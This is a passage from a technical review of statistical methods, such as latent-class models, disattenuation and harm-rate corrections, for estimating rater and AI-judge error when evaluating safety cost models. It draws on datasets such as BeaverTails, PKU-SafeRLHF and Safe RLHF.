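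Even with enough raters, every solution has a counterpart with the classes swapped that makes the votes equally probable. In the swapped solution, a prevalence of 10% becomes 90%, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 becomes one with a sensitivity of 0.01 and a specificity of 0.1. Statisticians call this label switching. Okkaoglu and colleagues prevent it by requiring each test's sensitivity to be at least 1 minus its specificity, so that no test does worse than guessing. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, match names to classes using about five items known to belong to each class, which also works when there are more than two classes.

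### Two raters and two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give another way to estimate error rates with only two raters. They apply two tests to people from two populations with different disease rates and assume that each test has the same error rates in both. This gives six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six independent observed proportions, three from each population.

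Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test, in two populations. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% among 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 71.7% among 1,322 people from a Missouri sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the tine test 3.3%. These rates agree well with the estimates, but the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study, so the check is not fully independent.

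A base model and its safety-trained version could serve as the two populations for a pair of raters, since their harm rates should differ widely. But Hui and Walter's method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same for both models, which is risky. Suppose both raters have a specificity of 0.9 on both models. Half of the base model's responses are harmful, and each rater catches 90% of them. Only 5% of the safety-trained version's responses are harmful, but the harm is subtler and each rater catches only 60% of it. The method would then estimate harm rates of 49% and 1.9%. The first is close, but the second is less than half the true rate, so safety training would look more successful than it was. The mistake couldn't be detected from the votes, because the method's six estimates fit the six numbers perfectly.

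### Three-way correlations

A simpler three-way comparison estimates how well a cost model correlates with T without estimating anyone's sensitivity or specificity. If the cost score C and the labels of raters A and B are related only through T, and each has a straight-line relation to it, then

r(C, A) = r(C, T) × r(A, T)

r(C, B) = r(C, T) × r(B, T)

r(A, B) = r(A, T) × r(B, T)

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

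r(C, T) = √( r(C, A) × r(C, B) / r(A, B) )

With r(C, A) = 0.50, r(C, B) = 0.45 and r(A, B) = 0.40, the cost model's correlation with T is √(0.225/0.40) = 0.75. The same steps give 0.67 for A and 0.60 for B.

This method is Spearman's disattenuation without assuming that the raters are equally reliable. If they are, r(A, B) equals the reliability ρ1, the cost model should have the same correlation r with both raters, and the formula becomes r/√ρ1. It also works for graded severity ratings and continuous cost scores, whereas a two-class model would require converting both to binary verdicts.

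Nutrition researchers call this the method of triads. They use it to compare people's unknown true diet with three measurements: a food questionnaire, a more detailed food record, and a chemical marker in the body. *Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) derives the correlation between geophysical measurements and an unknown target in a similar way.

*Applying the triads method in the validation of dietary intake using biomarkers* (Yokota, Miyazaki and Ito, 2010) reviewed 16 diet studies with 27 to 161 participants. The triads method sometimes gave impossible results. In one study of vitamin B12, the three correlations were 0.66, 0.21 and 0.05, and the questionnaire's estimated correlation with true intake was 1.66. Small samples can cause this, and so can errors shared by the questionnaire and the record, such as lapses of memory. Some researchers therefore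 treat the estimate as an upper limit and the questionnaire's raw correlation with the chemical marker as a lower limit.

Small samples would cause similar problems for harm ratings. With 100 responses, the standard error of r(A, B) in the example is about 0.08. If the other correlations are held fixed, raising r(A, B) by two standard errors lowers the cost model's estimate from 0.75 to 0.63, and lowering it by the same amount raises the estimate to 0.98.

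### Scoring the cost model

A latent-class model gives each response i a probability of harm, p_i. Using these probabilities directly to evaluate the cost model seems more careful than turning them into labels and counting matches, which treats a probability of 0.66 as if it were certain. The cost model's apparent sensitivity is then the sum of p_i over the responses it flags divided by the sum of p_i over all responses.

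The table shows the results each method would give for the panel in the first example, using human votes only. One cost model is perfect. The other has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, and its errors are unrelated to the raters'.

| Method | Apparent sensitivity, perfect cost model | Apparent sensitivity, imperfect cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Match with majority vote | 0.88 | 0.72 |
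| Match with more likely class | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Weight by probability | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Fit a line to the probabilities | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Weighting by probability does worst. Among responses with p = 0.66, a perfect cost model flags exactly the harmful ones, but the weighting gives it only 0.66 of a point for each. The human votes don't distinguish these responses, so the method gives a cost model no credit for distinguishing them correctly.

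The last row uses the probabilities differently. Among responses with the same probability p, the expected share that the cost model flags is

(1 − Sp_C) + p × (Se_C + Sp_C − 1)

where Se_C and Sp_C are its sensitivity and specificity. This is a straight line. Its height at p = 0 is the cost model's false-alarm rate, and its height at p = 1 is its sensitivity. The imperfect cost model would flag 10% of responses at p = 0, 56% of those that only A flagged and 80% at p = 1. A developer can estimate the line by regressing the cost model's verdicts on the probabilities. It will be correct only if the probabilities are, and only if the cost model doesn't share the raters' errors.

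Alternatively, the latent-class model can include the cost model as another rater with its own confusion matrix. If the assumptions hold, this gives valid estimates of the cost model's error rates and makes full use of the data. The cost model can also serve as the third rater when only two people have labelled each response.

The evaluation can become circular because the cost model's votes now help determine the labels used to judge it. Majority voting gives a simple example. Suppose half the responses are harmful, and the raters are two people, each independently right 90% of the time, and a cost model that guesses at random. The people agree on 82% of responses. On the other 18%, the cost model's vote decides the majority, so it always matches the majority label. The cost model therefore matches that label 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 = 59% of the time, although its true accuracy is 50%.

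A latent-class model would give this coin-flipping cost model no weight, since its votes are unrelated to anyone else's. But an informative cost model can influence the gold labels it is scored against. If the imperfect cost model from the table is added to the three raters, its vote decides the inferred label whenever A disagrees with both other raters. It therefore matches the label on all of these responses, and its apparent sensitivity rises from 0.74 to 0.82, slightly above its true sensitivity.

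Circularity is more serious when the panel includes several retrained versions of a cost model, or several language models from one family. These models are likely to make the same mistakes, so the class that best fits all the votes may be the one they assign, whatever people think. Estimating the human raters' error rates from human votes alone, before adding the cost model, prevents the cost model's output from changing what counts as harm. Comparing these estimates with those from a joint model would show how much the cost model influences the joint estimates.

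### Few labels per rater and few harmful responses

Estimating a separate confusion matrix for each rater requires many labels per rater. If 5% of responses are harmful, a rater who has labelled 40 has seen about two harmful ones. If they flagged both, their estimated sensitivity is 1, and the model will treat their next "safe" vote as proof that a response is harmless. Passonneau and Carpenter reduce this problem by adding a small fractional count to every cell of the matrix.

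Graded ratings need even more data because the basic model treats the grades as unrelated categories. For K grades, it has K(K − 1) free parameters per rater (*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, 2013). That is 20 parameters per rater for a five-point severity scale, or 340 for a team of 17.

Models can also pool information across raters. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes models in which raters share confusion matrices, to prevent overfitting. A hierarchical model is more flexible because it gives each rater a separate matrix, but pulls it towards the group average, most strongly for raters with few labels. Paun and colleagues tested several versions against expert labels. In one dataset, raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and each of the 800 items had ten labels. The other dataset came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players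 mark what phrases in a text refer to.

| Method | Accuracy, sentence task | Accuracy, Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One matrix for all raters | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Separate matrices (Dawid–Skene) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Separate matrices, pulled towards average | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Allowing for differences between raters improved accuracy on both datasets. Pulling the estimates for individual raters towards the average helped little on the first dataset and reduced accuracy on the second. In the second, a few skilled players provided most of the labels and many weaker players provided the rest, so the average described neither group well. On two other datasets, majority vote did about as well as any model. Harm raters selected by a qualifying test may also be similar to one another, in which case a latent-class model would add little to majority voting.

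If a second rater checks only the responses that the first one flagged, we can't estimate how much harm the first rater missed. Walter and Irwig point out that the second rater then adds two unknown error rates but only one new number to estimate them from. Other raters must also check some of the responses that the first rater called safe.

When harm is rare, even a large sample may contain too few harmful responses to estimate sensitivity precisely. In the X-ray study, the 95% interval for reader 2's miss rate runs from about 2% to 69%, despite 1,692 X-rays. If someone had known which 92 men had thickening, the standard error of reader 1's miss rate would have been about 4 percentage points instead of 11. For a policy that produces harmful responses 2% of the time, 1,000 responses would contain about 20 harmful ones, and estimates of the miss rate would be even less certain. Specificity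 is much easier to estimate, because nearly every response provides evidence about it.

### Difficult responses

The basic model assumes a rater is equally likely to catch any harmful response, but some harm is easier to spot. Suppose raters catch 95% of blatant harm and 35% of subtle harm, and the two are equally common. Each rater then catches 65% of harmful responses. Two raters both catch 51% of them, compared with the 42% that conditional independence implies, and the model wrongly attributes this extra agreement to rater accuracy.

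One remedy is to give each response a difficulty. The model then calculates the chance of a correct label from the rater's ability minus that difficulty. Paun and colleagues found that a model with both ability and difficulty had an accuracy of 0.93 on the sentence task, the same as the hierarchical model without difficulty. They couldn't fit it to the Phrase Detectives data, which were too sparse even with an average of seven labels per item. The larger BeaverTails release has less than half as many ratings per response, so it provides even less evidence about each response's difficulty.

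### Repeated judgements from one judge

Variation in difficulty has a larger effect when one automated judge rates the same response many times. Developers often do this with language models, whose answers vary from run to run. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight language models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. They used three prompts and 250 human-labeled answers, and collected ten verdicts per answer from each combination of model and prompt.

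Repeated verdicts on the same answer were strongly correlated, even among answers of the same true class. If the correlation is ρ, then N verdicts carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the 150 answers in the balanced part of the data, where about half were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking more often barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. A cost model that always returns the same score is the extreme case. Its ρ is 1, and running it again adds nothing.

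A standard latent-class model treats the ten verdicts as independent. When many answers have zero or ten positive verdicts, it estimates that the judge almost never errs. Across 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, it underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the value calculated from the human labels.

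Zhang and Martinez replace it with a beta-binomial model. Each answer has its own chance of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on the true class. One extra parameter, ρ, sets how much these chances vary. They proved that if ρ is unknown, three verdicts per answer are too few, four may also be too few, and five are enough except in special cases. On the balanced data, 90% of the model's 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the rate calculated from human labels. But the intervals were 0.53 wide on average, about half the possible range, so they often gave little idea of the rate.

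The correction also fails when the correlation is very high. In simulations with ten verdicts and a true error sum of 0.25, the beta-binomial model underestimated the sum by 0.02 when ρ was 0.5, but by 0.19 when ρ was 0.9. The standard model underestimated it by 0.09 and 0.22, respectively.

How well the model separated correct from incorrect answers depended mostly on J, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The inferred probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 96% of the time when J was above 0.8, but did no better than chance when J was below 0.2. Zhang and Martinez therefore recommend estimating J from a small set of human labels before relying on the model.

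Human labels can also be included in the model. Labelling 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.12 to 0.03 in the settings where J was positive. This probably overstates the benefit, since the labelled subset had almost the same share of correct answers as the full set, which random sampling wouldn't guarantee. The extra labels did not improve the ranking of the remaining answers. A developer using such a judge on harm could greatly improve the estimate of a policy's harm rate by checking a random subset by hand, but this would not show which unchecked responses are harmful.

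## When raters and the cost model make the same mistakes

Disattenuation, noise ceilings and latent-class models all treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. But if most raters miss the same kind of harm, these methods count their shared mistake as agreement, and a cost model trained on their labels can look accurate because it misses that harm too.

### Shared error in the attenuation formula

To include such mistakes, split the rating error into two parts:

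Y = T + S + E

S is the error that every rater makes on a given response, and E is random error that differs between raters. For simplicity, suppose S is unrelated to T. Shared error raises the covariance between two raters from σ_T² to σ_T² + σ_S², so the ratings look more reliable than they are. It can also change the covariance between the cost scores and the ratings:

cov(C, Y) = cov(C, T) + cov(C, S)

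The last term is positive if the cost model tends to err in the same direction as the raters on the same responses. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the apparent reliability then gives

corrected r = cov(C, T + S) / (σ_C·√(σ_T² + σ_S²))

The corrected correlation is the cost model's correlation with T + S, the average rating the pool would give. The correction removes the random error but leaves the shared error, S, in the target.

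Let f be the share of the raters' covariance that comes from shared error, and g the share of the covariance between cost scores and ratings that does. The correlation with T is

r(C, T) = corrected r × (1 − g)/√(1 − f)

Suppose σ_T² = 2, σ_S² = 1 and σ_E² = 2. The table compares two cost models that correlate equally well with T. One makes only its own errors (C = T + U, where U has a variance of 2). The other has learned the raters' shared error (C = T + S + U, where U has a variance of 1).

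| | Own errors only | Learned the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cost model's correlation with one rater | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| True correlation with T | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The correction is too low for one model and too high for the other. With these variances, the two effects cancel if the cost model reproduces about 45% of each shared error. A developer can't determine f or g from the ratings and scores alone, so can't tell which column applies.

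### Agreement of 90% and accuracy of 80%

The same thing happens with safe/unsafe verdicts. Suppose the raters and the cost model are all wrong on 15% of responses, perhaps because the harm takes a form that none of them recognizes. On the other 85%, each errs independently 6% of the time. Any two of them agree on

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.94² + 0.06²) = 90.4%

of responses. The correction for rater noise from the discussion of ceilings, with 90.4% as both the cost model's observed accuracy and the agreement between raters, gives

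½ + 0.404/√0.808 = 95%

The cost model is right on 0.85 × 0.94 = 80% of responses. The 95% figure is how often it matches the verdict that raters tend to give, including the 15% of cases where that verdict is wrong.

In the same example, a better cost model recognizes the overlooked harm and is right on 94% of all responses, with independent errors. It agrees with a rater on only 76% of responses, and the correction puts its accuracy at 79%. A developer who chose between the two models by corrected accuracy would pick the worse one.

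Adding raters doesn't help. Three raters would be unanimous on 86% of responses, and about 17.5% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. If the raters made independent errors and each was right 95% of the time, they would be unanimous equally often, but only about 0.02% of those verdicts would be wrong.

A large panel of raters could reveal that random errors are more common on some responses than on others. But if raters depart from their usual verdict 5% of the time on every response, there is no such difference to detect. The votes would then have exactly the same pattern as votes from accurate raters with independent errors, so no analysis of the votes could distinguish the two situations.

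### How a cost model learns its raters' mistakes

Training a cost model on many people's labels tends to average out their individual errors but keeps the shared ones. If nearly every rater labels coded threats as safe, the cost model minimizes its loss by scoring them as safe. Collecting more labels from the same pool of raters reinforces this mistake.

Developers often test the cost model on a held-out part of the dataset it was trained on, so the test ratings come from the same raters, guidelines and harm categories. The screening and quality checks for BeaverTails also rewarded raters for matching the research team, so any misjudgement by the researchers could have spread to all the raters. Shared errors raise the noise ceiling as well as the model's score, so a score below the ceiling doesn't rule them out.

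In PKU-SafeRLHF, the harm categories also shaped the prompts. Ji and colleagues had language models write 78% of the prompts, giving the models examples and rules for one of the 19 categories at a time. Harms outside those categories are therefore likely to be rare in both the training and the test data, so a cost model could miss them with little effect on its measured accuracy.

Ji and colleagues also trained a safety classifier on these labels. It matched 93% of the dataset's safety verdicts, compared with 88% for Llama Guard 2 and 78% for the original Llama Guard. Meta had trained both Llama Guard models on other data. The new classifier may be better at recognizing harm, but it could also have learned this dataset's definitions and mistakes. Testing all three classifiers on labels from another source would help separate these explanations.

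People and AI labelled the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF jointly, which Ji and colleagues say made the labels much more consistent. Greater consistency can come from fewer mistakes or from more shared mistakes. Suppose two people working alone are each right on 85% of responses, with independent errors. They agree on 74.5%. Now both see a suggested verdict from an AI that is right 88% of the time. Each keeps 97% of its correct suggestions and overturns 30% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 89% and their agreement to 90%. Estimating accuracy from that agreement, on the assumption that errors are independent, would give 95%, a gain of 10 percentage points instead of the actual 4.

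Joint labelling improved the labels in this example, but agreement between the two people no longer measures their accuracy, because both often accept the same wrong suggestion. A cost model trained on the labels can also learn the AI's mistakes. To measure how much the suggestions contribute to agreement, a developer could hide them from some raters and compare agreement with and without them.

### Checking labels against a different rule

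Raters can also make the same mistake because their rule omits a harm or because they apply the rule too loosely. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) looked for labels with such errors using a system of language models. One model argues that a response violates a written policy, another defends the response, and a third gives a verdict. The policies came from OpenAI and MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI safety benchmarks.

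The system flagged some responses that human labellers had marked as safe. In one, a model explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. In another, a model agreed to help write fake news that would cause panic. Suleymanov and colleagues judge both unsafe under the MLCommons policy. A cost model trained on the original labels could learn to score such responses as safe, and a test on similar labels would count those scores as correct.

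These are selected cases, so they don't establish how often the labels change under the MLCommons rule or whether they change systematically. The models in CourtGuard could also misread the policy. Estimating the rate would require people to relabel a random sample, including responses the system didn't flag.

Suleymanov and colleagues give clearer evidence that agreement depends on the rule. When they added OpenAI's policies to the MLCommons policy and kept the responses and labels the same, agreement with the labels on JailJudge, a benchmark of attempts to get around safety training, rose from 84.0% to 88.7% with one underlying model and from 82.3% to 87.0% with another.

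Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label responses to nine kinds of attack under the MLCommons policy. Agreement between the annotators had a kappa of 0.79. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a classifier whose instructions closely followed the same policy, matched 92% of these labels, and WildGuard, which uses its own definitions, matched 88%. On eight other sets of responses, WildGuard averaged 86% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard averaged 82%. The researchers attribute GPT-OSS-Safeguard's strong result to the matching policy, although the responses also differed from those in the other eight sets. If the policy omits a harm, both the annotators and a classifier that follows the policy closely will tend to miss it.

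### How shared errors bias latent-class models

Often only some raters share errors. Medical statisticians have simulated this case with diagnostic tests, where two tests may be wrong about the same patients because both detect the same antibody. Dawid–Skene latent-class models assume that raters don't share errors in this way.

In 2024, Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four tests, two of which tended to catch and miss the same patients. They varied the sample size, prevalence, error rates and strength of the correlation across 504 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. They then fitted a model that assumed independent errors. The model overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. It also tended to underestimate prevalence.

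The direction of the error makes sense because the statistical model treats the extra agreement between the correlated tests as evidence of accuracy and counts some of the patients that both tests miss as healthy. If the correlated pair were a rater and a cost model trained on that rater's labels, the statistical model would tend to overestimate how much of the harm the pair detects and underestimate how much harm there is.

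The 95% intervals for the correlated tests' sensitivities contained the true values about 18% of the time overall, but only 5% of the time with 5,000 patients, because a larger sample narrows the interval around a wrong estimate.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports that shared errors can also make an independent test look worse. The study simulated four blood tests with correlated results and one independent test with a specificity of 99%. When the blood tests tended to miss the same patients and the model did not account for this, it underestimated the independent test's specificity, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 8% of the time. For harm ratings, the equivalent would be four raters from one pool and one outsider. If the outsider catches harm that the pool misses, the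 model tends to count those correct flags as false alarms.

Even so, the model that assumed independence did better than one that treated the fifth test as perfect. The fifth test had a sensitivity of only 65%, so treating it as perfect meant counting many correct positives on the blood tests as false alarms. This made the estimated specificity of the blood tests 10 to 20 points too low.

### Detecting and modelling the dependence

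A common way to look for shared errors is to fit the independence model and compare the predicted and observed correlations for each pair of raters. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that this check usually flags the wrong pair. It flagged the correlated tests in 12% of datasets and the two unrelated tests in 65%.

For example, in one setting all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so each pair would agree on 82% of patients if errors were independent. Shared errors raised agreement between the two correlated tests to 87%. The fitted model came close to this, at 86%, by changing its estimates of prevalence and accuracy. Those changes made it predict only 79% agreement between the two unrelated tests, which actually agreed on 82%, so the mismatch appeared in that pair instead of the correlated one. Stronger correlations made the check less likely to identify the correlated pair.

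It is therefore better to decide in advance which raters might share errors, based on how the raters work. Keddie and colleagues used a model that gives each patient a hidden characteristic, such as severity, that makes all four blood tests more or less likely to detect the disease. When the blood tests shared misses, allowing for this raised the coverage of the intervals for the independent test's specificity from 8% to 97%. When errors were independent, the more flexible model reduced precision by no more than 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend using it even if shared errors seem unlikely. A version that also allowed shared false alarms was harder to fit and failed their checks in up to 13% of simulations.

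Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested another approach, which adds a term for each pair of tests that may share errors. Including the right pairs reduced bias substantially, but not always to zero. In simulations based on tests for childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 patients, the correct model still overestimated two tests' sensitivities by about 7 points on average. The bias shrank with 5,000 patients. Few of the simulated patients had the disease, so the data contained little information about which tests failed together. A safety-trained policy with few harmful responses would pose the same problem.

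They also tried including a term for every pair of tests, with prior distributions that pull unneeded terms towards zero. In the hardest setting, where four of five tests shared both misses and false alarms, this identified only 13% to 15% of the true dependencies, and 22% of the fits failed to converge. They suggest adding outside information about prevalence or the accuracy of some of the tests.

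Such models work only if the shared errors are detectable in the votes. If every rater and the cost model miss the same harm, as in the 15% example, an extra term for each pair can't recover it.

### Nine AI judges with about two independent votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether combining AI judges from different companies avoids shared error, using nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

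The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under the formula for repeated verdicts from one judge, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five provide 1.96 of these votes on average, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the 15% example, where errors have a correlation of 0.70, nine raters would be equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

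The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli's simulation predicted that the majority vote would be right on about 94% if the judges had the same error rates but made independent errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the correlation between the judges' errors.

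Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Judges' errors were only slightly more correlated within a company than between companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than a majority vote. On the other three datasets, it did slightly better than the majority on one and about the same on the other two.

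Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three language datasets, roughly twice as many as the AI panels. But this comparison favours people because the majority human label was used as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made counted as correct and a model that avoided it counted as wrong. Kohli also didn't study harm ratings, where errors could be more or less correlated. Measuring that correlation requires trusted labels, so a developer can't calculate the effective number of votes from the judges' verdicts alone.

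### Finding mistakes that everyone shares

A second pool of raters can reveal errors specific to the first. In the example with variances of 2, 1 and 2, a new pool might have a shared error of the same size but unrelated to the first pool's. Two raters from the same pool would then correlate at 0.60, but raters from different pools at only 0.40. Both cost models in the earlier table would correlate at 0.45 with a new rater. Dividing by the square root of the correlation between pools gives 0.45/√0.40 = 0.71, which is correct for both models. Using the correlation within the new pool would still give 0.58.

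For this calculation, some responses need ratings from both pools. The new raters should also differ from the old ones in relevant ways, such as employer, training or background. If both pools follow the same guidelines, errors in the guidelines will remain in both sets of ratings. With different guidelines, a lower correlation between the pools may mean they are measuring different things.

Experts can help too, but most shared errors remain if they settle only the disagreements. In the 15% example, two raters disagree on 9.6% of responses. Even if experts resolve all of these correctly, 15.3% of the final labels will be wrong, because the experts never see the responses on which both raters made the same mistake. Experts also need to check a random sample of the responses on which the raters agree, without seeing the raters' labels.

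Simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues (2024) give some support for adding experts to a latent-class model. When the two correlated tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 and the two independent tests had 0.9, the independence model's estimates were unbiased on average, and the check for shared errors identified the correlated pair every time. But the experts would need to be much more accurate than the other raters and not share errors with one another. The three psychiatrists who agreed so little on the severity of mental-health responses might not meet that standard.

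Developers can also include responses whose correct labels are known among those that raters and the cost model judge. Suppose two raters each miss 20% of the known harmful responses. If their errors are independent, about 4% of these responses will be missed by both raters. If both raters miss the same 15%, they share most of their errors. Comparing a rater's errors with the cost model's in the same way measures the shared errors that inflate the cost model's apparent accuracy.

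Planted items can reveal only the kinds of mistake that developers thought to test for. Obvious examples will make both the raters and the cost model look accurate. A more useful set would include dangerous advice in calm, polite language and harmless text with alarming words, since the Safe RLHF cost model appears sensitive to keywords. Developers would also have to keep the planted items out of the training data.

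### Reporting a range of assumptions

When nobody can measure the shared error, researchers can report how the result changes with its assumed size. The table does this for a cost model and raters who all agree with one another on 90.4% of responses. Each row gives the result for a different assumed share of responses that the cost model and raters all get wrong. On the rest, they are assumed to err independently, at whatever rate produces the 90.4% agreement.

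| Everyone wrong on | Correlation between errors | Cost model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 85% |
| 15% | 0.70 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 75% |

Each additional percentage point of shared error lowers the accuracy by about one point. An error correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's judges, would mean shared mistakes on about 3.5% of responses and an accuracy of 91%. That correlation comes from another task, so it is only a rough guide.

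For graded ratings, the range depends on f and g. Suppose the corrected correlation is 0.71, as in the earlier example, and a quarter of the covariance between raters comes from shared error (f = 0.25). If the cost model shares none of that error (g = 0), the true correlation is 0.82. If g is also 0.25, the true correlation is 0.62. If g is 0.40, which could happen if the cost model relies on misleading keywords more heavily than people do, it is 0.49.

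The choice of dependence model can also change estimates from real data. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients. The estimated sensitivity of one of them, bacterial culture, was 60% when the model allowed the other tests to share misses, 74% when it allowed shared false alarms, and 67% when it allowed both.

Having experts check a small sample can narrow the range. In the 15% example, when a rater and the cost model agree, both are wrong about 17% of the time. If experts checked 200 randomly chosen responses on which the two agree and found 34 mistakes, the 95% interval for this error rate would be about 12% to 22%. If the cost model is right on half of the disagreements, as in the example, its accuracy would be between about 75% and 85%. This calculation assumes that the experts are right, but it needs no assumption about the correlation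 between errors.

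## How rater errors distort harm rates and comparisons between policies

Developers often care more about what share of a policy's responses is harmful than about whether a cost model and its raters agree on each response. Averaging over thousands of responses removes most of the chance variation in the estimated share but not the bias, because raters' false alarms and misses rarely cancel out.

### From the true harm rate to the flag rate

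Suppose a share π of responses is harmful. Raters flag a harmful response with probability Se and a safe one with probability 1 − Sp, so the share they flag is

q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Suppose raters have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and 2% of a policy's responses are harmful. Out of 1,000 responses, the raters flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. The measured harm rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

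A cost model that classified every response correctly would flag 2% of responses, so a developer who trusted the raters would conclude that it misses most of the harm. The same developer would think a cost model that flagged 6.7% was right, regardless of which responses it flagged.

Solving the formula for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected harm rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.02. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models. They also show that the flag rate is too high when π is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 33% for these raters, and too low when π is above it. Raters who have the same error rates on every policy therefore overstate the harm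 from a safe policy and understate the harm from a very harmful one.

When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. If a developer assumed a specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 3.1%, while assuming 0.94 would give 0.8% and assuming 0.93 would give a negative rate. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 0.8 instead of 0.9 would give 2.3%.

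To measure the error rates, raters must judge some responses whose true class is known. Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error of the corrected rate:

SE² = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m_harmful ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of ordinary responses rated, and m_safe and m_harmful are the numbers of known safe and known harmful ones. With 2,000 ordinary responses and 200 of each known kind, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, about as large as the harm rate itself. Raising the number of known safe responses to 2,000 cuts it to 0.9 points, while adding known harmful ones barely changes it. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals that included all three sources of uncertainty contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it.

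### Raters who exaggerate or hide the gap

Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are harmful and the cost model flags only 2% of all responses. The true gap is 8 points, and the cost model misses at least four-fifths of the harmful responses. The table shows the gap that different raters would report.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Raters' harm rate | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 8 points |
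| 0.9 | 0.95 | 13.5% | 11.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5.9% | 3.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2% | 0 points |

Raters with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flag 4.5% of all responses as harmful and miss harm in 1%, which makes the measured gap 3.5 points too large. Raters with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99 miss harm in 5% and wrongly flag 0.9%, which shrinks the measured gap by about half. In the last row the gap disappears, which could happen if the raters and the cost model recognized only the same obvious kinds of harm.

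The measured harm rate differs from the true rate π by (1 − π)(1 − Sp) − π(1 − Se), where the first term is false alarms and the second is missed harms. As safety training lowers π, false alarms outnumber missed harms, so even raters who miss half of all harm can overstate the harm rate. With a true rate of 1%, the raters in the third row would flag 1.5%.

### How constant errors shrink a difference

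If the raters' error rates are the same for policies A and B, subtracting one flag rate from the other gives

q_A − q_B = (π_A − π_B)(Se + Sp − 1)

Raters with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 would report a fall in the harm rate from 50% to 2% as a fall from 47.5% to 6.7%. They would get the direction of the change right but report a drop of 41 percentage points instead of 48. In relative terms, they would report that training removed 86% of the harm when it removed 96%.

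In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses to a set of evaluation prompts. The workers labelled 53.08% of the responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, as harmful, and 2.45% of those from Beaver-v3, the policy after three rounds of training.

The workers flagged few of Beaver-v3's responses as harmful, so they can't have raised many false alarms. If few of the responses were truly harmful, the workers' specificity on Beaver-v3's responses was at least about 97.5%. Raters with a specificity of 95% would have flagged about 5% of the responses even if all of them were harmless.

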